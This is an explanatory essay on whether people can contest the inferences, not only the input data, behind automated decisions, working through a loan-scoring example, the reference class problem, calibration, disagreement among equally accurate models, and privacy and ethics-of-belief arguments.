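# Contesting inferences, and not only data, in automated decisions about people

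## What is the difference between contesting data and contesting an inference?

Banks, employers, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use statistical models to draw conclusions about people. A model's input data are recorded facts about a person, such as income or missed payments. Its output is an inference, a conclusion about the person that the organisation derived rather than recorded, such as a credit score, a label like "frequent traveller", or a forecast of how long a job applicant would stay. The organisation then bases a decision on the inference. Most legal procedures for disputes let people correct the input data but offer little recourse against the inference. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the late 2010s over whether people should be able to challenge the inference as well.

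### One refusal, two disputes

Suppose that a person applies for a loan, and that the lender's model computes a score, s, from three inputs:

s = 0.04 × income (in thousands a year) − 0.05 × debt ratio (in per cent) + 0.2 × years of credit history

The debt ratio is the share of monthly income spent repaying existing debts. The model converts the score s into an estimated chance of repayment with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The lender approves an application only if the estimated chance is above a threshold of 0.8, which means that s must be above 1.386.

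The applicant earns 40,000 a year. The lender's file shows a debt ratio of 30 per cent and four years of credit history. The score is therefore 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.9, the estimated chance of repayment is 0.71, and the lender refuses the loan.

In the first dispute, the file is wrong. The ratio of 30 per cent is based on debt payments of about 1,000 a month, but 400 of that is the instalment on a car loan that the applicant has already paid off. The true ratio is 18 per cent, which raises the score to 1.5 and the chance to 0.82, so the same model now produces an approval. A letter from the car lender is enough to prove the error, and nobody has to question the formula. Correcting an error does not always change the decision. If the true ratio had been 25 per cent, the chance would have been 0.76 and the refusal would have stood. This applicant needs a ratio below about 20.3 per cent to be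 approved.

In the second dispute, every input is right, including the 30 per cent. But the applicant has rented a flat for six years and paid rent equal to the loan instalment every month. That seems relevant to whether they can keep up the loan payments, and the model has no field for it. If the applicant sends the lender six years of receipts, the score will still be 0.9, because there is no wrong entry to correct. The disagreement is about the 0.71. The lender may reply that a tenant who takes out a loan usually has to keep paying rent as well, but that is an argument about what to conclude from the facts, which a procedure for correcting files does not cover.

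Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat contesting data and contesting an inference as separate grounds for overturning a decision. An applicant who proves that an input was wrong can accept the lender's model entirely and insist that the lender apply it to the corrected input. An applicant who brings new evidence accepts the inputs but objects that they are incomplete.

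### Four things a person might challenge

The refusal has several parts, and an objection to one of them need not touch the others.

| Object of the challenge | In the loan example | What the applicant might argue |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact | The debt ratio of 30 per cent | The true figure is 18 per cent |
| The inference | The estimated 0.71 chance of repayment | Six years of rent payments point to a higher chance |
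| The model or rule | The choice of inputs, their weights and the 0.8 threshold | A lending model ought to include rent, or 0.8 is too strict |
| The decision | The refusal | The lender should have offered a smaller loan |

A challenge to the model or rule has the widest reach, because changing either one affects everyone who applies. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) treat this as a separate kind of question, which they call justification. Whether a lender may use a model at all depends on the model's record across the whole population, and on considerations such as fairness and legitimacy. Most applicants lack the statistical training to judge that record, so Huang and Grote hold developers and institutions responsible for proving reliability. A person who contests a single decision, by contrast, has to find the error.

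The threshold is part of the rule because no fact about the applicant can show where it should lie. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender would have approved this loan on the same data and inference. A lower threshold leads to more bad loans, and a higher one leads to more refusals of people who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that choosing between these errors is an ethical decision for the lender, even though it enters the system as a number.

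A decision can also be unsound even when the inference behind it is sound. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer with a model that predicts how long employees stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast for one applicant as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the application. The employer gets from the data to the rejection in three steps: it applies a pattern found among other people to this applicant, infers a personal quality from the forecast, and decides what to do about it. Accurate retention forecasts would not show that the model measures diligence, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. The applicant could accept the forecast and contest the character judgement, or accept both and argue that neither is a good reason for rejection.

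### Verifiable and predictive inferences

How a person can challenge an inference depends a good deal on whether anyone can check it. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) compares two statements: that Jessie is a homeowner, and that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years. A company might infer either from spending patterns. The first is a verifiable inference, because a land registry entry would show whether Jessie owns a home now. The second is a predictive inference. The five years have not passed when the lender uses it, so Jade has no document that could refute it.

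The 0.71 in the loan example is also a prediction, and refusing the loan makes it harder to test because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. It is also difficult to say what it would mean for such a forecast to be wrong.

Some inferences fit neither description well. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities that advised on the law until 2018, used the example "Titius is a good worker and merits promotion". This is an opinion, and it is hard to name any present or future event that would settle it. Wachter and Mittelstadt group opinions with predictions as inferences of low verifiability. They expect an organisation to correct a verifiable inference once shown proof that it is wrong, because both sides benefit from accurate data. A person can contest a prediction or an opinion only by argument, for example that the source data were irrelevant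 or that the organisation considered too little information.

The boundary between input data and inference is less clear than it looks in the loan formula. The debt ratio goes into the model as a fact, but someone had to compute it, and the lender had to decide which payments count as debt and whether to use income before or after tax. Two lenders could record different ratios for the same household without either making an arithmetic error. Wachter and Mittelstadt set out the Working Party's four types of personal data. A person provides some data directly, such as an email address. Organisations observe other data, such as location or typing patterns. They derive a third type in a simple step, such as working out a country of residence from a postcode, and they infer a fourth, such as a credit score. The debt ratio looks like derived data. Yet Wachter and Mittelstadt define an inference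 as information created through deduction or reasoning rather than mere observation or collection, and by that definition the ratio is also an inference. In practice people treat it as data because anyone with the payslips and loan statements can repeat the division.

Inferences also become input data when they move between organisations. A credit bureau, a company that keeps files on people's borrowing, may compute a score from an applicant's file and sell it to a lender. The lender may then enter the score into its own model alongside income and age. The bureau's inference is now part of the lender's input data, so if the applicant complains that the score is wrong, the lender can truthfully answer that it copied the number correctly.

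### How organisations produce inferences

The loan formula is a small example of a scoring model. To build one, developers take the records of past borrowers whose outcomes they know and have a computer find the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. The model then applies these weights to a new applicant's inputs. Commercial models can have far more inputs and formulas that are much harder to read, but they often also produce an estimated probability that the lender compares with a threshold.

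Online platforms produce another kind of inference, the profile label. Wachter and Mittelstadt's examples include Facebook's labels for users' political leanings and the retailer Target's predictions of which customers were pregnant. Such labels mostly serve to select advertisements, and the person seldom sees them, but the advertisements can still reveal them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian users, with more than 435,000 views. The model inferred age, gender, education, employment status and party preference about as well as human judges or better, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. An outsider with access to someone's screen can thus draw new inferences from the advertisements that the platform chose using its own.

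Language models have made it possible to infer things about people from ordinary writing, without special training data or a form to fill in. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She has not stated her position at work, her relationship with the manager or her state of health, but a language model can plausibly guess all three. Weak clues also add up over time. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions part-time work, worries about rent and university deadlines. Each reveals little alone in a post, but together they suggest an age and an income.

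Several research groups have measured how often such guesses are right. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used 240 real profiles from a United States health survey. For each profile, a language model played a person with those characteristics talking to a chatbot about a difficult time, under instructions to keep personal details private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and made up to three ranked guesses for each of 21 attributes. Its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of its guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. The first guess was right 93.5 per cent of the time for marital status, 86.7 per cent for age and 64.8 per cent for occupation.

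These percentages cover only the attributes that the model attempted, about nine in each conversation. Its first guesses were right for about a third of the full list of 21. The invented conversations also revealed more about mental health and less about age and sex than real counselling sessions did. Even so, if 76.5 per cent of about nine first guesses are right, each conversation still produces roughly two false statements that the person might want to contest.

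Tests on real writing cover fewer attributes. Khan and colleagues used the Reddit histories of 208 people, after removing comments that stated the user's age or sex outright. Their system, running on the older model GPT-4o, inferred age and sex correctly in 84.6 per cent of cases, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. A simpler method, which gave the model the whole history at once, reached 94.8 per cent on the 143 users whom every method in the comparison could process. On invented posts with eight attributes to infer, including income and occupation, the Khan system scored 86.7 per cent.

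Most of these attributes are verifiable, so a person could disprove a false one, but they would first have to learn of it. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a selection of inferences drawn from their own chat histories, the participants were more often curious than upset. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when it was true but they did not want the system to know it. Some wanted false inferences corrected or removed. Others would accept an accurate inference but wanted to control who else could use it, which correcting data would not let them do.

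### Explanation, recourse and contesting

Three responses to the loan refusal are easy to confuse. An explanation shows the applicant how the model calculated 0.71, for example that the debt ratio took 1.5 off the score. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision later, for example by paying off debts until the ratio is below 20.3 per cent and reapplying. Contesting means arguing that the refusal, or the inference behind it, is wrong or unjustified and that the lender should review or reverse it.

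An explanation may help someone seek recourse or contest a decision, but Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that explaining a decision does not justify it. A lender can accurately describe a bad inference. According to Huang and Grote, recourse aims at a future decision and contesting at a past one. Someone who seeks recourse takes the refusal as correct and asks what to do next, while someone who contests it believes the lender got it wrong.

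Advice on recourse can therefore miss the point of a complaint. In the first dispute, the lender would tell the applicant to lower the debt ratio to 20 per cent when the true figure is already 18. In the second, the applicant could pass the threshold by waiting about two and a half years until the credit history is long enough, but that is odd advice for someone who has already made six years of monthly payments of the same size. The lender also has less reason to help an applicant contest a decision than to help with recourse. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contesting as adversarial, since an institution that helps a person find its error risks losing trust or facing a claim for damages.

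## Can a prediction about a person be wrong when the data are right?

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for the loan described above, and the model gives each of them a 0.71 chance of repayment. Suppose also that every file is accurate and the estimate is right for the group, so about 710 of them would repay if the lender approved everyone. The lender's threshold is 0.8, so it refuses all 1,000, including the 710 or so who would have repaid. An applicant who insists that they would have repaid is probably right, but the lender can reply that it had no way of telling who would repay and who wouldn't. Whether any one of these refusals was a mistake depends on what counts as a correct decision.

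### Two standards of correctness

Freiesleben and colleagues take the decision maker's aims for granted in both of the standards they define. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Neither standard covers a person's objection to that aim or to the threshold.

Under the first standard, the correct decision depends only on the outcome. Let y(i) be 1 if person i would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision, d*(i), equals y(i), with 1 meaning approval and 0 meaning refusal. "Normatively correct" means correct under the principle the lender has adopted, whether or not that principle is a good one. By this standard, the lender made 710 mistakes.

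No lender can meet this standard reliably, because repayment lies in the future. The second standard therefore looks at what the known facts support. Let x(i) be the person's true inputs, which in the loan example are income, debt ratio and years of credit history. Let p(x(i)) be the probability that someone with those inputs repays, and let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the threshold. The epistemically correct decision, d(x(i)), is then:

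d(x(i)) = 1 if p(x(i)) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Each of the 1,000 applicants had a 0.71 chance of repaying, which is below the lender's cutoff of 0.8, so all 1,000 refusals are epistemically correct, meaning correct as a matter of knowledge. By choosing 0.8, the lender accepted in advance that it would turn away many people who would have repaid. Philosophers call this accepted risk of error "inductive risk".

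The lender knows neither p nor x for certain. It has a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and the inputs in its file, x̃. Its decision, d̂, is to approve if p̂(x̃) is above τ. An epistemic error can therefore come from the file or from the estimate. When the file showed a debt ratio of 30 per cent and the true ratio was 18, the error was in x̃. But suppose the file is accurate and people with these inputs repay 84 per cent of the time. The model's estimate of 0.71 is then too low, and each refusal is epistemically wrong even though the files contain no false entries.

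The two standards can also conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant for whom all the observable evidence points to default, but who later wins the lottery and repays. Refusing that person was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The reverse can happen if a poor model leads a lender to refuse someone whose inputs warranted approval, but who then loses their job and could not have repaid. The epistemic standard is usually more useful to a person contesting a forecast on the day of the refusal, because evidence about p may already exist, while nobody can yet observe y.

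### The reference class problem

The epistemic standard needs a value for p, and that value depends on which facts about the person go into x. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants have paid their rent on time for six years, and that 85 per cent of these would repay the loan, against 65 per cent of the other 700. Then 255 and 455 of them would repay, 710 in all, so 0.71 is still right for the whole group. But an applicant with the rent record has a chance of 0.71 as one of the 1,000 and of 0.85 as one of the 300, and 0.85 is above the threshold. If the same applicant changed jobs last year, and only 60 per cent of recent job changers would repay, there is a third figure, 0.60, and none of the three contains an error.

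This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named it in the twentieth century, though the logician John Venn had discussed it in 1866. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. Here that might be long-term tenants who have recently changed jobs, but if the lender's records contain only four such people, they are too few to give a reliable repayment rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe the same trade-off for a life insurer predicting whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer compares Alice only with people identical to her, it has nobody to compare her with. If it includes people who differ from her, it has to decide which differences to ignore, and each choice can give a different death rate. They argue that training a model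 automates this grouping but does not avoid the problem.

Philosophers disagree about whether one of the figures is the person's true probability. The reference class problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome in a group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of it, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. The problem raises a metaphysical question, whether a single correct probability exists for one event, and an epistemic question, how anyone should choose the group. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) defends the hope that there is a fact about the correct group, even if people may never be sure what it is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, treating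 probabilities as something people construct when they build models, and concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that switching between interpretations will not help, because one still has to work out which objective considerations should shape a belief about this person.

Freiesleben and colleagues define epistemic correctness relative to a chosen set of inputs. Their definition does not require each person to have a single true probability, so a dispute over a loan does not depend on philosophers agreeing that one exists. Under this definition, the same refusal can be correct relative to three inputs and incorrect relative to four. If a lender tells an applicant that their chance of repayment is 0.71, the lender can support at most the claim that 71 per cent of people who match the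 applicant on income, debt ratio and credit history repay. The applicant can accept that claim and still ask why the lender chose those three inputs.

### What calibration establishes

Organisations often defend a score by pointing out that it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the people who receive a score of r, the share who turn out to have the predicted outcome is also r:

P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r

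Here s is the score and Y is the outcome. The 1,000 applicants satisfy the calibration condition at s = 0.71. Calibration is useful evidence because it rules out a serious fault, a score that is wrong for the group as a whole. If 850 of the 1,000 would have repaid, the score would be too low, and everyone in the group would have grounds to object.

But calibration concerns averages. If 80 per cent of a lender's applicants repay, the lender could give every applicant a score of 0.8, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between applicants. The 0.71 in the example above is also calibrated, even though 85 per cent of the tenants with good rent records repay and only 65 per cent of everyone else does.

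A stricter test requires calibration within particular groups, such as women and men. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, often made by supporters of this test, that a score then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu describes a model that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80 per cent chance of the outcome, to people in eight groups of equal size, divided by race, age and sex. The model is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, is one of the people with a score of 8.

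| Group to which Emily belongs | Share of those scored 8 who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

As is well known, a group average may not fit every member. Hu objects that Emily belongs to several groups with different averages, and calibration does not show which one to use for her. Testing calibration on more groups helps, but it cannot fully solve the problem. Unless a model is perfect, someone can always define a group made up of the people it is wrong about, and the model will not be calibrated for that group.

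An applicant can still use calibration to contest a score. If they show that a large, relevant group they belong to repays much more often than its scores predict, they have found a fault in the estimate. A lender that has passed the usual calibration tests has shown only that its scores are reliable on average, so 0.71 may still be the wrong figure for this applicant.

### When equally good models disagree

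Developers building a model have to choose the type of model, settings such as the speed at which it learns, and the random numbers that start the training. Different choices often produce models that are about equally accurate overall but lead to different decisions about the same person, a problem known as predictive multiplicity. Researchers call the collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

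Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to work out a minimum chance of error. Suppose that a lender trains 100 equally good models, and that for one applicant 62 of them lead to refusal and 38 to approval. For the given inputs and threshold, either refusal or approval is epistemically correct. If it is refusal, 38 models are wrong, and if it is approval, 62 are. At least 38 of the 100 are therefore wrong about this applicant, and a model drawn at random from them has at least a 0.38 chance of being wrong. In their Theorem 4, the general rule is:

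P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

The left-hand side is the chance that a randomly drawn model gives the wrong decision. The right-hand side is the smaller of the two shares of models, so it can never be more than 0.5. An estimate of this smaller share from a limited number of models tends to be slightly low. For example, if the true split is even, a sample of 100 models will seldom divide exactly 50 to 50, and any other split makes the smaller share less than half.

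The models may produce different decisions because their estimates all lie close to the threshold, say between 0.78 and 0.82. The estimates are then similar, and the applicant is a borderline case. The decisions may also differ because the estimates are far apart, say between 0.5 and 0.95, which means the training data leave the applicant's chance of repayment very uncertain.

The proof is short and correct, but an applicant could easily read too much into the 0.38, which covers errors in both directions. If refusal is the correct decision, the 38 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved the loan, and an applicant who was refused got the right answer. This particular refusal has a 38 per cent chance of being wrong only if one also assumes that each of the 100 models is equally likely to have the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues come close to assuming this, because they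 hold that models from the same process with the same performance have an equal claim to represent the truth. A lender might have good reason to disagree, for example if its chosen model did better than the others on more recent loans, in which case the model was also not a random draw.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are correct. If the file has the wrong debt ratio, all 100 models may give the same prediction, but it will be based on a debt ratio the applicant doesn't have.

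A more serious limit is that the bound falls to zero whenever the models are unanimous, even if all of them are wrong. Models trained on the same records share the gaps in those records. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, looked for people who fell outside the range of the training data, meaning outside the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training examples. They found that this applied to about half the test cases in a widely used dataset on American incomes and about 15 per cent of patient records in a dataset from the United States veterans' health system. Some were only slightly out of range, but a considerable share of those in the income data were well outside it, and Yousefzadeh and Cao judged many of the patient records too far outside to be medically acceptable. One case in the income data was a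 highly educated woman from Thailand who worked as a manager and had a low income. A prediction for such a person can still be right, but if 100 models trained on those records agreed about her, their agreement would be weak evidence, since none of them had learned from anyone much like her.

Roth and Tolbert object from the other side, that developers need not accept widespread disagreement between models. If two models, A and B, disagree, developers can pick out everyone to whom A gives a repayment chance more than 0.05 higher than B does. In that group A's average forecast is also more than 0.05 higher than B's, so the actual repayment rate cannot match both. If the group is large enough, developers can use the outcomes to show that at least one model is inaccurate and to improve it. They can then repeat the check on the improved pair. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, for two fairly accurate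 models, about 800 rounds and 34,000 records would bring the forecasts within 0.05 of each other for 95 per cent of people. The check is worth running even on models that have passed many calibration tests because, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, two models can fit the data equally well on a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about individuals.

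This is a good reason for a lender not to dismiss large disagreements as inevitable, but it is less help to a person at the threshold. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method does not solve the problem for a single individual. Forecasts of 0.78 and 0.82 are within 0.05 of each other, yet one leads to refusal and the other to approval. A lender will also have few outcomes for the kinds of people it usually refuses, so it may be unable to test the models where the disagreement matters most.

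### How many people are affected

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured the disagreement between models for RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and built 78 alternative models, each within about one percentage point of the best error rate they had found. They compared the models' predictions for the 1,881 releases of 2019. All 78 models agreed in nearly 70 per cent of cases, and two models picked at random agreed 91 per cent of the time.

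So about 30 per cent of these people would have received a different prediction from at least one of the models. For some of them the disagreement is slight, since one model out of 78 that differs from the rest is enough to count, which gives a minimum chance of error of 0.013. The average disagreement of 9 per cent comes entirely from this 30 per cent of people, which corresponds to a split of about 64 models to 14 for each of them, or a minimum chance of error of about 0.18.

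The models could have disagreed far more. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35 per cent of people might agree with one another as little as 54 per cent of the time. The Catalan models made largely the same mistakes even though they gave very different weights to the same facts, and most of their disagreement was close to the threshold. These results also show the limits of Theorem 4. Singh and Castillo's original scoring models were right about only 65 per cent of the people released in 2019. If models with that record agree 91 per cent of the time, most of their wrong predictions must be shared. Some of those will be reasonable forecasts followed by an unlikely outcome, as with the lottery winner, and others may come from poor estimates. Counting how many models agree cannot distinguish between the two.

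Other systems may show more disagreement. Singh and Castillo accepted a model only if its error rates were similar across demographic groups and progress in rehabilitation could never raise its risk score. They suggest that these conditions may have made the predictions more similar. Earlier studies without such conditions often found substantial disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use for the same purpose.

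The result also depends on how the researchers produce their models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which is the same quantity as the smaller share of models in Theorem 4. They tested it on artificial data in which half the cases were toss-ups, with a true ratio of 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 records and varied only the settings, the ratio came out much too low. It was roughly right when they drew new records for every model, and mostly so when they trained just 200 models on random resamples of the original records. Data from a large American household survey showed the same pattern, with the fewest conflicts when every model had the same training records. A lender that changed only the settings could therefore understate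 how much its models disagree.

The definition of "equally good" can shift the figure the other way. Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model within ten percentage points of the best model's accuracy, which was about 78 per cent in the survey data. A model that is right 68 per cent of the time is not obviously as good as one that is right 78 per cent, and a lender could fairly object if most of the models with conflicting predictions came from the bottom of that range.

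One measure in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts how often good models disagree about slightly altered versions of a person's inputs. The models might all refuse an applicant but disagree about nearly identical cases, which would make the unanimous refusal look less secure.

### Accurate forecasts with unwarranted labels

An organisation can also misdescribe a sound forecast. An employer who treats a low retention forecast as a sign of poor diligence may be right about how long the applicant would stay, but the evidence is about departures, not character. Researchers in psychology and measurement call this a lack of construct validity, which means that the evidence doesn't support the meaning people give to a measurement.

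Better forecasts would not close this gap. Suppose that one explanation of the employer's records is that less diligent people leave early, and another is that managers give certain recruits the worst shifts and those recruits leave. Both explanations fit the same list of departures. Mukundan and colleagues put the point in a formula. If o stands for everything the employer has observed and z for the hidden quality, then:

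p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The records can determine p(o), the pattern of what happened, but they do not constrain q(z | o), the link between those events and the hidden quality, here diligence. More records of the same kind will therefore not show which explanation is true. The employer would need a different kind of evidence, such as samples of the applicant's work, and would also have to show that those samples measure diligence.

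The same mistake can arise when a model leaves out a relevant fact. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a university that predicts students' performance from test scores and treats the prediction as a measure of academic potential. Suppose that, among students from equally good schools, each extra test point goes with 0.3 extra points in university grades. Each step up in school quality adds another 0.4 points to grades, and students with one more test point come, on average, from schools half a step better. In a model that uses only test scores, each test point will then add 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 points to the predicted grade, and two-fifths of that comes from the school. The forecast may still be useful for predicting grades, but a low forecast doesn't show that a student from a poor school lacks potential.

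Sometimes the outcome in the training data is a doubtful measure. Arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes, so a model can predict arrests accurately without measuring how dangerous anyone is. Comparing 100 models would not reveal this, because all of them would be trained on the same arrests. Singh and Castillo avoided arrests for this sort of reason and counted people as reoffenders only if they returned to prison on a new sentence.

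Mukundan and colleagues use a model's detection of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina as an example of a justified inference. The disease visibly damages the retina, so there is a clear connection between the photograph and the label. They add that detecting the disease does not settle how a clinic should treat the patient.

The loan score is fairly well supported as long as the lender describes it as an estimated chance of repayment, since the model learned to predict repayment. If the lender labels the applicant "financially irresponsible", it needs evidence beyond the score. The applicant could then accept the 0.71 and dispute the label. Mukundan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the lender, because a person cannot be expected to prove a trait that nobody can observe.

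## Do people have a moral claim over what is inferred about them?

A lender's poor estimate or unwarranted label does not necessarily entitle the applicant to complain. People often form mistaken opinions of one another without owing anyone a hearing. An applicant who objects to the 0.71 chance of repayment could mean that the lender should never have calculated the figure, should not have refused the loan because of it, or should at least have considered the applicant's side before treating the matter as settled.

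A claim against drawing the inference would forbid the calculation. A claim against using it would allow the calculation but restrict what the lender does with the result. A claim to a hearing would let the lender calculate and refuse, provided that it considers the objection and answers it. An argument for one of these claims may give little support to the others.

### Privacy and public facts

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of the people a user followed and alerted the user if someone seemed to be struggling. Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and the charity did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned. It said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity shut the app down nine days after the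 launch.

The charity's defence resembles the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's position in 1975. Thomson held that people who let a private fact become public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. They would then seem to waive it over anything that others can work out from the fact. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject this. In their view, the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how people present themselves, and nobody can waive a right without intending to. Their main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. She posts her DNA online under her own name to support medical research, without realising that a specialist could find the disorder in it. Because she didn't intend to reveal the diagnosis, she keeps her right over it, and a researcher who spots it and tells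 the newspapers violates that right.

The argument applies to drawing the inference as well as to using it, as in telling the newspapers. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her disorder from her stories, the attempt alone would infringe her right. Rumbold and Wilson accept this for any observer who knows that the person wants to keep the fact private. But they add that people often cannot help noticing things, and that other moral considerations can justify an infringement, as when a detective looks into a suspect's life. The duty also covers only facts that the observer has reason to think the person would want to keep private, which would exclude Annabel's eye colour.

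Some readers may feel that Annabel should have known better. In *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, Hanin (2022) compares her to a person who keeps sending sensitive emails to mistyped addresses without checking them, and asks whether either retains a right to privacy. Someone who leaves the keys in a car still owns the car, and Rumbold and Wilson likewise hold that carelessness does not cancel a right.

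Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, which holds that an agent who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck tend to vote Republican, and correctly infers that Jones does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics private, but he chose to talk about the truck, and Tim obtained the other data legitimately, so Mainz sees no point at which Tim could have violated Jones's right to privacy. The reasoning follows Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which any distribution that arises from a just starting point by just steps is just.

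Mainz also argues that the rival view demands too much. Suppose Tim already knows about the correlation and knows he could not stop himself from drawing the conclusion. Under that view, he would have some duty to look away when Jones drives home, or to cover his ears when Jones mentions the truck, even though Jones is happy to tell him about it.

This is a good objection to a duty on neighbours, but it has less force against a duty on companies. A company draws such conclusions voluntarily, because somebody has to build and run the model. The argument from legitimate steps also assumes that drawing the inference is legitimate, which is the point in dispute. And the Inference Principle protects only inferences from legitimately obtained information, while Mainz is willing to concede that companies and governments obtained much of their information illegitimately.

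Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look* that a statistical guess can invade privacy as looking can, even though it yields only a probability. Using an X-ray device to see inside someone's safe is a standard example of a privacy violation. If it is wrong because the contents could help someone to harm the owner, inferring that the safe very probably holds those contents can be wrong for the same reason. An employer who is 90 per cent sure that an applicant is pregnant, for example, can discriminate about as easily as one who has seen the test. Munch calls the interest at stake "credal privacy", after credence, the philosophers' word for a degree of confidence. Which inferences violate privacy depends on why privacy matters, a question Munch leaves open.

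Privacy suits some disputes over inferences much better than others. Jones has a complaint because Tim's inference is true. Mainz stipulates that the inferences under discussion are correct, and Munch leaves it open whether a gay man loses any privacy when others have strong but misleading evidence that he is not gay. But most people who contest a loan refusal think the lender is wrong about them, and future repayment is not a fact they have been hiding. Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character, because they think the moral community should decide whether someone is wise or upright. An applicant could therefore appeal to privacy if the lender inferred an illness from card payments, but could hardly do so to dispute the 0.71 or the label "financially irresponsible".

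### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Another argument would cover false inferences as well as true ones. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu argues that people can wrong one another by what they believe, not just by what they say or do. In one example, Mark, who has been sober for eight months, comes home from a reception smelling of wine that someone spilled on his sleeve, and his partner Maria concludes that he has been drinking. Basu thinks Maria owes him an apology for the belief, even though the evidence supported it. In another, a racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and decides that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has just cooked curry, so the belief happens to be true, and he will never learn that the hermit holds it. Basu maintains that the hermit still wrongs him.

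Basu's explanation is that people owe it to one another to relate as persons, and not to treat each other as objects to study and predict. A page from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute applies a similar idea to COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, and suggests that the tool's prediction about a defendant named Brisha Borden wronged her whether or not she learned of it or the judge acted on it. If that is right, scoring people could wrong them before anyone makes a decision. But Basu accepts that treating someone as predictable is sometimes excusable or even invited, and a loan applicant has more or less asked the lender for a prediction.

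Enoch and Spectre argue in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that beliefs don't in themselves wrong people ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). If Maria owed Mark a chance to explain, or a more careful look at the evidence, and didn't give it to him, then on their view that failure wronged him, rather than her belief.

Enoch and Spectre's main argument concerns degrees of confidence. Suppose Maria never quite believes that Mark is drinking, but goes from 10 per cent sure to 80 per cent sure. Mark would have much the same complaint. A cautious defender of wrongful beliefs can say that so much is at stake for Mark that Maria needs unusually strong evidence before she believes he is drinking. But that reply does not obviously help with confidence, since Maria would be ignoring relevant evidence if she stayed at 10 per cent. A bolder defender can say that she should disregard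 the evidence for Mark's sake. Maria would then have to think that the evidence shows he is drinking but that she refuses to believe it on moral grounds, and Enoch and Spectre doubt anyone can coherently think this.

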